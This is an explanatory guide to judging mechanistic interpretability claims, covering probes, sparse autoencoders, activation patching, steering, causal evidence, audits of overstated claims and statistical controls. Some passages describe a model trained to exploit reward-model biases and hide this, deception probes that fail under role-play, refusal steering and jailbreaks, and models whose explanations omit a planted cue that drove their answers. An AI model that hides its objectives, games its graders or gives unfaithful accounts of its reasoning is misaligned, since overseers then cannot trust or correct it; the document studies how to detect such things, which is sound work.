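# How to evaluate the claims of mechanistic interpretability research

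## What interpretability research claims about a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a long series of arithmetic operations. An automatic training process sets the numbers that govern those operations, so developers know how they trained a network but not what procedure it learned. That procedure can be surprising. For example, researchers analyzed a small network after it had been trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and found that it used Fourier transforms.

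*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the research into three steps: breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to detect behaviour, such as deception, that tests of a model's outputs would miss.

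That hope depends on the testing step, and testing is often weak. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize results shown only on carefully selected examples and the lack of comparisons with simple baselines. They add that the field tends to reward explanations that persuade people over those that match what the network does.

### Inside a transformer

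Most of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, components compute an update from the current vector and add it to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ does the following:

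$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Every update is an addition, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the components added. This makes it reasonable to ask how much a single component contributed.

$\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for a group of attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a weight for each position available to that token, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the token's vector. $\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second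 matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The network's activations are the numbers it computes along the way, including the neurons' values and the residual stream.

Components often work together. Take the sequence A B C A B, where the sensible next token is C. In a small two-layer transformer, a head in the first layer adds to each position some information about the token before it, so the position of C includes information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to give a high weight to the position of C, which raises the score of C as the next token. The second head is called an induction head, and the pair is a simple example of a circuit, a small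 set of components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a network by labelling its neurons one by one. Attention heads have the same problem. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each concept separately. Most researchers nonetheless look for directions as well as neurons, and use the word "feature" for a direction or neuron that supposedly represents one concept.

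### The basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To build one for sentiment, they might run several thousand film reviews through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression that separates favourable reviews from hostile ones. High accuracy on new reviews means the activations contain enough information to predict sentiment.

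A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. An encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the original from them. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Nothing in this formula mentions concepts. Researchers, or a language model working for them, supply the names afterwards by looking at the passages on which each feature is strongest.

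Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The rest of the computation runs as usual. A drop in performance is evidence that the component contributed to the behaviour. If performance does not drop, the component may still have contributed, because other components may do the same job or make up for the loss.

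Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on the same sentence about Italy, stores the output of one attention head, and inserts that output at the same place in the run about France. If the answer moves towards "Rome", the head carries information that affects which city the model names. The usual measure of this effect is $M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$, where $M$ is, for example, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

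Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Researchers often find $v$ by subtracting one average activation from another. For a refusal direction, they take the average on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on matched requests it answers. Moving the activations along this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. Researchers also steer by setting a sparse autoencoder's feature to a chosen value.

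### Six kinds of claim

Papers use these tools to support claims of quite different strength. The sentences in the last column are illustrations, not quotations.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | How a paper might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | An internal signal predicts a property of the input or of the model's behaviour | "A probe on layer 20 predicts with 95% accuracy whether the model will refuse." |
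| Feature | A direction or neuron stands for one concept | "This feature represents deception." |
| Circuit | A small set of components and connections produces a behaviour | "These twelve attention heads are the circuit for continuing repeated sequences." |
| Algorithm | The network carries out a particular procedure | "The network adds two numbers by turning them into angles and combining the rotations." |
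| Temporal | Something happens at a certain point, either in training or while the model produces an answer | "Induction heads form abruptly, just as the model gets better at learning from its context." |
| Steering | The effect of steering reveals how the network works | "Adding this direction makes the model more truthful, so the model uses it to represent honesty." |

A feature claim includes a predictive claim and adds a causal one. On the definition that Barez and colleagues use, a feature's activation must predict the concept and also influence the behaviour connected with it. A direction that passes only the prediction test may be nothing more than a good probe direction. A circuit claim identifies parts, whereas an algorithm claim describes the computation that the parts perform. During training, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same.

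### Three rungs of evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching claims with evidence using a three-rung ladder from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference. The first rung, association, covers claims that A goes together with B. The second, intervention, covers claims that changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, covers claims about whether B would have been different in a particular case, given what happened, if A had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. *What's your Use Case?*, a 2023 workshop paper, had already split the goal of mechanistic interpretability into separate claims along the same hierarchy, each with its own method of evaluation.

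Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a researcher wants to know how a model does so.

At the level of association, the researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict the outcome $y$, meaning that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. If they do, the researcher may write that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. Earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the decision to refuse. If most of the refused prompts were about weapons, for example, a probe that detected that topic would predict refusal well.

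To reach the second rung, the researcher changes the activations and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal. Here $do(\cdot)$ means that the researcher sets the value instead of letting the network compute it. A clear difference is evidence that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. Barez and colleagues likewise note that successful steering along the refusal direction leaves open whether the model also represents refusal in other ways, across other layers and components.

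The counterfactual question is about a single event. For example, a particular jailbreak $x_0$ worked, and the researcher asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. A good answer supports a claim about that run only. To say anything about other prompts, the researcher needs a structural model, which specifies which variables influence which. Pearl's three-step procedure for answering counterfactual questions is to infer the background factors behind the observed case, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with the background factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching performs only the second step.

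This last rung is the least settled part of the scheme. In medicine, nobody can give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient at the same time, so counterfactual claims rest heavily on assumptions. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, altering an activation in one of the runs, and compare the outputs. If the computation is deterministic and the claim concerns only that activation, it is hard to see what else a counterfactual claim would need. Requiring a structural model makes more sense when the claim concerns a concept such as harmfulness, because someone then has to specify which activations carry the concept and what should stay fixed while it changes. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in a transformer as open.

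The two lower rungs, association and intervention, are better established, and they separate most of the claims in the table. A purely predictive claim needs only association. Feature and circuit claims need interventions, and an algorithm claim needs interventions whose results the proposed algorithm correctly predicts. Temporal claims about training usually rest on association, since researchers compare copies of a network saved at different moments, though they can also alter the training run and see what changes. Steering is itself an intervention, but showing that a direction changes the behaviour does not by itself show that the network uses that direction, because a direction can mix several concepts or exploit a route that the network does not normally use.

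An experiment can supply the right type of evidence and still produce results that fit several explanations equally well. This is the problem of identifiability. It matters when a paper describes "the circuit" because that phrase implies there is only one.

### How often claims outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. They extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026, drawn from major conferences, workshops and preprints. They rated each claim twice, once for the rung of its method and once for the rung of its wording. The wording rating relied largely on verbs. "Predicts" and "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" and "causally affects" counted as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" went on the third rung. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher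 rung than its method.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main round of rating under human oversight. It found a gap in 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these gaps were one rung, typically a patching experiment written up as the discovery of a mechanism. Another 12.4% of claims had a gap of two rungs, typically a probe result reported as what the model "encodes". Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps well. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

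These percentages are uncertain, partly because they depend on the model and procedure used to rate the claims. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, rated the same claims from a fixed set of instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5's figure dropped to 41.9% under this procedure. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method ratings, above the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance, but 0.56 for the language ratings. All seven models agreed on the rung of the language for only about a third of the claims. Agreement between language models is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they learned from overlapping text. The researchers themselves checked 43 of the claims, a minority, against the original papers,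 and 84% of those needed no correction.

Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can recover the information, but the rating scheme counted even "may encode" as a third-rung claim. The same paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. If the ratings had followed the checklist, many of the two-rung gaps would disappear. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or a definite article, the overall rate fell to 47.0%. They ask readers not to cite the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and they mention a paper that made strongly worded claims about a learned algorithm and whose findings several groups have since replicated. The audit is more useful for identifying phrases that tend to overstate the evidence than for estimating an error rate.

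A second audit, Lin and Liu's *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which their causal conclusions follow. Suppose that patching a head changes a model's answer, and a researcher concludes that the behaviour normally runs through that head. The conclusion holds only if the patch did not activate a parallel route that is usually idle. A larger patching effect does not test this assumption, because the effect could come through the idle route. Lin and Liu object that papers report such effects, or measures such as faithfulness (how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour), as if these settled the causal question. They point out that economists routinely state the assumptions behind their causal studies so that others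 can challenge them.

Lin and Liu's larger audit found no section devoted to identification assumptions in any of its 30 papers. This evidence is limited because the two human coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract rarely shows what sections a paper contains. A smaller audit of 10 well-known papers provides better evidence because a single coder searched the main texts. It also found no dedicated section, but six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions in part. None contained what the coder counted as a test that could falsify an assumption, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand in both audits and do not offer the results as estimates for the whole field.

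The coders also judged whether each of the 30 papers used a performance measure in place of a causal argument. The count was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did so, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the patching papers' better record to earlier work that had shown in detail how patching can mislead.

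## Falsification tests and controls

In a falsification test, the researcher states before seeing the data what result would count against the claim. In the earlier patching example, copying an attention head's output from a sentence about Italy moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome". To test the claim that the head carries the identity of the country, a researcher could also copy its output from another sentence about France, which should leave the answer near "Paris". If both copies disturb the answer equally, the head may still matter, but the original result is no longer evidence that it carries the country's identity.

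Many of the checks in interpretability papers cannot fail even if the explanation is wrong. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) includes three examples. McCann analysed a small transformer trained to track nested brackets and set four numerical thresholds before starting. Three turned out to be sanity checks, which are good for catching bugs, but passing them is not evidence that the explanation is right. One compared the network's weights with a description McCann had written from those same weights, so the error was zero by construction. The other two compared predicted and measured effects of interventions, using a formula that makes them equal apart from a small numerical error. Only the fourth check, which compared the network's outputs with those of an ideal bracket-tracking algorithm, could fail, and the network missed that threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann also applied the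 three sanity checks to separately trained copies of the network, where they could fail. They did, with correlations between prediction and measurement of 0.52 to 0.69 against a threshold of 0.99.

Benchmark scores put methods on a common scale, but they aren't falsification tests, because benchmarks usually don't specify which score would refute a particular claim. If a circuit reproduces 85% of a model's performance, evaluators still have to decide whether 85% is enough and measure what an arbitrary circuit of the same size would score. Scoring the arbitrary circuit is a negative control, a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent.

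### The dead salmon

The best-known negative control in brain imaging used a dead salmon. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. An MRI scan divides the head into small cubes called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical volume, and the software tests each one for a change in signal while the photographs are showing. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the researchers found a cluster of "active" voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. After they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

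Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 components of a neural network that have nothing to do with a behaviour, each at the 5 percent level. About 50 will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{1000}$, which is almost exactly 1. With 14 tests, it is already above one half. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 components would then need a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which is strict enough to miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

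*Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present their images, points out that the message of the dead salmon study was to correct for multiple comparisons. People often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" more broadly, for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation.

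Méloux and colleagues replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random ones. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found several nominally significant correlations between its activations and the sentiment of the reviews. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Other groups have obtained plausible explanations of random networks using sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction, as Méloux and colleagues had earlier using circuit discovery.

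Correcting for multiple comparisons should dispose of the correlations. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy is real. Random layers scramble the input without destroying it, so a review full of "awful" still produces different activations from one full of "excellent". Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline, and Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with randomised versions of itself. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as probe accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

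$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not be expensive.

In their experiments, which used 100 randomised networks each, some familiar results shrank or disappeared. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but did not differ significantly from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the usual baseline. A claim about geography held up better. Probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the token vectors accounted for about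 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Randomised layers lowered that figure to about 38%. The trained layers ended up clearly above the randomised ones, though training added much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A probe can still read sentiment from a layer of BERT, so these results don't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. But the evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that training built a representation of sentiment there. Another control, resetting a single block of layers, tests what that block contributes. Méloux and colleagues themselves call such tests a low bar, because two incompatible explanations can both beat a random network.

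*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, argues that the control also has to go through every step of the analysis, including the selection of results. A researcher who tries 1,000 directions and reports the best one should compare it with the best of 1,000 directions on the randomised network. Comparing it with a single random direction is a less obvious version of the salmon mistake.

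### A planted cause and three matched controls

Comparison with a random network rules out only those explanations of a result that need no training. A trained network can give a favourable result by accident in more ways, because some components matter for producing any fluent text and almost any disturbance changes the output a little. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, designed controls for these cases. The experiments test whether, when a language model explains its own answer, the computation behind the explanation draws on what caused the answer or works from the answer alone.

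Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause for models' answers by adding a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The sentence reported that a domain expert had chosen option X, which was always wrong. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points over the same questions without it. The models rarely mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. In three of the four models eventually tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the cue, and in the fourth 6.4% did.

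That silence doesn't settle the matter, since the cue could influence an explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models, holding the answer fixed at X and comparing each prompt with a version in which the expert had chosen another wrong option, X′. Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a network uses a piece of information, and each of them can come out positive for reasons unrelated to that information. The remedy in every case is to measure specificity, the target's effect minus that of a matched control:

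$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

Here $I_C$ is the intervention aimed at the cue and $I_0$ is one built by the same procedure without the cue's identity.

Attribution is evidence that a few components account for most of an effect. Those components might matter for any text, so the control is a random set of components of the same types from the same layers. On one subset of the data, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as the random set. On an independent subset, the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required, and the signal was also too weak compared with its spread.

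Claims about transport also need controls. Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, and the readout moved by 0.194. But any foreign activation might move it. When the patched activations came from a run with the cue naming X′, the readout moved by 0.189, almost as much. In a corrected comparison that kept the prompts the same length, the part of the effect that depended on which option the cue named was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022. An earlier version had reported a sizeable effect because deleting the cue had shifted every later word to a new position.

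The last kind, recoverability, produced the most instructive failure. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activation on question $i$ with cue $c$ as

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic},$$

where $\alpha_i$ belongs to the question, $\beta_c$ to the option that the cue names, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is noise. Subtracting the activations for the two versions of a question removes $\alpha_i$, and fitting the differences gives a direction $v$ from $\hat\beta_X$ to $\hat\beta_{X'}$. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the fit reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 on held-out questions, meaning that it accounted for 95% of the variation in those differences. The model's activations plainly contained the identity of the cue.

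To test whether the explanation depended on the cue direction, Eftekharizadeh erased it, replacing $h$ with $h - \langle h, v\rangle v$, and measured how the next-word probabilities changed at the start of the explanation. The effect was 0.0028, on a scale where 1 is the change produced by swapping the cue itself. This was tiny, but it was the largest effect of the cue direction in the study, and its interval excluded zero. In all three repetitions, it also exceeded the effect of a random direction matched to the general shape of the activations.

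Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that said which option each cue named and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. This direction should not have encoded the cue's identity, but erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect originally attributed to that identity. The result failed the test fixed in advance, which required the upper confidence limit for this share to stay below 50 percent. The two edits were of similar size, so a larger edit doesn't explain the result.

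This control may be too severe. The scrambled fit uses the same differences between activations as the real one, and which options the cues name explains nearly all the variation in those differences ($R^2$ = 0.95). A direction fitted to scrambled labels therefore probably still lies mostly in the span of the few directions that separate the options, so erasing it may remove some real information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares, and calls the comparison a stress test rather than a clean isolation of the cue's identity. Even so, this control is more informative here than a random direction, whose effect the real one easily exceeded.

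Two other models failed differently. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and in Qwen3-8B the only effect of the expected sign was about 0.01% as large as the effect of swapping the cue. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when the intervention replaced the activation along the direction instead of erasing it. However, the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, which could explain the pass. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the difference in edit size, and did not change the criterion.

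For the three main models, the conclusion is that use of the cue is "not established", because the information could reach the explanation through another set of directions, a nonlinear code, or components that the experiments did not touch. The failed test means that the favourable statistic no longer supports the claim, but it doesn't refute the claim. A failed test counts against the claim only if it would have detected the effect had it been there, and Eftekharizadeh had only partial evidence of that. In earlier work with a different cue, the attribution procedure found 24 of 476 components that recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the *answer*. This shows that the procedure can find a strong effect, but not that it can find a weak one.

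### Unit tests for specificity

Programmers write unit tests, small automatic checks that a piece of code does what it should. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 paper, proposes something similar for claims about circuits and features. It starts from the observation that an intervention can change the target behaviour because it is too broad, or because it responds to particular words. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction represents negative sentiment. The paper's four checks would then look roughly like this:

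- Rewording. The effect should persist when "The film was terrible" becomes "I regretted buying a ticket". If it vanishes, the direction may respond to the word "terrible".
- Matched negatives. The effect should be absent from inputs that look similar but lack the property, such as "The film was not terrible at all".
- Off-target damage. Suppressing the direction should leave the model's grammar and arithmetic intact.
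- Cheap baselines. The direction should do better than a simple alternative with the same budget, for example one found by a keyword search.

The paper also recommends plotting an intervention's effect on the target against its off-target damage at several strengths, and calls the resulting curve a specificity frontier. Comparing these curves is fairer than comparing single numbers, because nearly any intervention has a large effect if it is strong enough. The supporting evidence so far is thin, consisting of a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In both, measuring only the effect on the target had hidden failures with particular words and with negation.

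The appropriate checks depend on the claim. If intervening on a sentiment direction also damages grammar, that counts against the claim that the direction represents only sentiment. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the model uses the direction for sentiment, since the same components can serve several purposes. Similarly, random baselines for sparse autoencoders, random circuits and steering controls of equal size each test a different kind of claim.

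### Fixing choices in advance

A control offers little protection if the researcher can keep adjusting the analysis until the result beats it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such adjustments can change an explanation. The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task of indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale ran circuit discovery under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the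 late layers. An analyst who chose the settings after seeing the results could have argued for either location.

This result comes from one small model on one task, and the figure depends partly on the rule for writing the statements. When Mahale left circuit size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the share of disagreeing pairs fell to 27%, which still leaves a lot of freedom for someone looking for a particular answer.

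Preregistration removes much of it. The researcher records the hypothesis, the data, the analysis and the threshold for success before seeing the results that will test the hypothesis. Mahale did this and also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, preregistered its tests by committing a short document for each model to a version-control system, which records when each change was made. Each document fixed the data split, the layers, the method for computing directions, and six predictions with a numerical pass mark for each. The paper reports every outcome, including the misses.

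Splitting the data matters because effects found during a search often disappear on new data. Eftekharizadeh developed the methods on one part of the questions, settled the remaining choices on a second, and used a third only once, for the final test. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the second part, with an interval that excluded zero, so a paper based on that part alone would have reported an effect. On the third part, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

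The site of an intervention also needs to be chosen independently of the result being tested. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one where the intervention worked has learned very little. Eftekharizadeh instead used separate data to pick the layer where the cue was easiest to recover. This avoids the circularity but tends to select early layers, close to the words of the cue, which may not be where the model uses the information.

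*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) discusses several objections to preregistration that apply equally well to interpretability research. One is that researchers have little reason to commit to a plan when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because they can run it again. The paper replies that cheap experiments also make it easy to try hundreds of variants and publish the one that worked. A better objection is that researchers can run the experiment privately first and then preregister the result. The paper would require them to disclose their pilot tests, which helps only if they are honest. Another objection is that preregistration would prevent accidental discoveries. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements, which seems right, provided that exploratory papers present their findings as hypotheses.

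It is a good sign when preregistered thresholds reject some hypotheses. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses about small recurrent networks failed their preregistered thresholds. But preregistration cannot make a poor choice of settings a good one. A researcher could have preregistered any of Mahale's 15,840 combinations of settings, and the plan would have looked equally rigorous whether the answer was "early layers" or "late layers".

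### Positive controls

A positive control is a case whose true mechanism is known, so researchers can check whether a method finds it. Without one, a null result is hard to interpret, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiments. Nobody knows the mechanisms of ordinary language models, so researchers build networks with known mechanisms to use as positive controls.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks. The network is compiled rather than trained, and the function of every working part is known, so if a method for finding circuits misses that attention head, the method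 is at fault.

Success on compiled networks is harder to interpret, because these networks are unusually tidy. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions, at right angles to those of all the others, so there is no superposition unless researchers compress the network afterwards. Most of the weights and activations are zero. A method that works only when concepts are separated this way could do perfectly on compiled networks and fail on a trained one.

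*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 transformers trained to have known circuits, with weights that look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues assign each part of the intended circuit to a component of the transformer. During training, they patch activations from one input into a run on another, in both the transformer and the intended circuit, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. An earlier version of this technique left the remaining components free to take part in the computation, so the real mechanism could differ from the intended one. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output.

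In a test on 16 networks with known circuits, ACDC, which searches for a circuit by removing connections one at a time, clearly outperformed a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons of circuit-finding methods on natural models, whose correct circuits were unknown, had been much less clear. Edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, did poorly in its basic form and well in an improved one.

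A ranking of methods on InterpBench may not carry over to large language models. Each InterpBench network performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues note that the networks have too few features to show superposition. A large language model performs thousands of tasks with the same components and often has backup routes. Training also defines the "true" circuit in each InterpBench network through patching, and several of the compared methods rely on patching or approximations to it, so the benchmark may favour methods that share its definition of a circuit.

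In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that programmers had coded into a network by hand met all three criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Either the discovered circuits are partly wrong, or trained models don't divide into circuits as cleanly as the criteria require. The results for the hand-coded circuits show that the tests can identify a clean circuit, but not which of these explanations is correct.

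*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, uses natural models instead. One track scores methods for finding circuits by their faithfulness, and another scores methods for locating a variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. Researchers had already studied two of its four tasks extensively, indirect object identification and arithmetic. The other two, both involving multiple-choice questions, were chosen because researchers had not studied them, which makes it less likely that a method does well only because its designers tuned it to familiar examples. MIB found clear differences between methods, but a higher faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is the true one, because there is no known mechanism to compare it against.

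Hidden-objective audits come closest to what safety researchers want from interpretability. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. Only the organisers knew it beforehand, so the teams could not fit their explanations to it. However, the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The exercise tested the whole investigation, so its result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Measuring that would require comparing teams with and without the tools but with otherwise equal access. The organisers also instilled the objective deliberately, by training the model on documents about it. An objective instilled this way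 may leave clearer traces than one a model picks up unintentionally in ordinary training.

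## Claims that an internal signal predicts behaviour

Papers use the word "predictive" for two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a signal inside a model predicts a label, for example that a probe can detect whether the model is lying. Such a probe can be accurate even if nobody knows why it works. The second is that an explanation predicts what the model will do in new cases, for example that it will stop making a certain mistake if someone renames a variable.

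### Training a deception probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a common recipe for training a probe. They fed the same simple statements of fact to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one, so only the instruction differed between the two labels. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained on activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that made the sentence true or false.

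They then recorded the activations $h$ at layer 20 and fitted a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ until this probability is high for examples with the deceptive instruction and low for the others. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit noise.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

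### Five tests for a probe

The most revealing test is usually on held-out data from a different source. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on separate parts of the same deception dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A probe trained on simple facts averaged only 0.689 across the ten. On one of them it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Picking the best pair of instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they picked after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper bound on what picking in advance would achieve.

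The new data has to differ from the probe's training data in more than topic. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Role-play is a harder change of setting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that an established truth probe did little better than chance when models played characters who contradict the facts. Applying the probe to a different token and adding a new type of question to the training data helped considerably.

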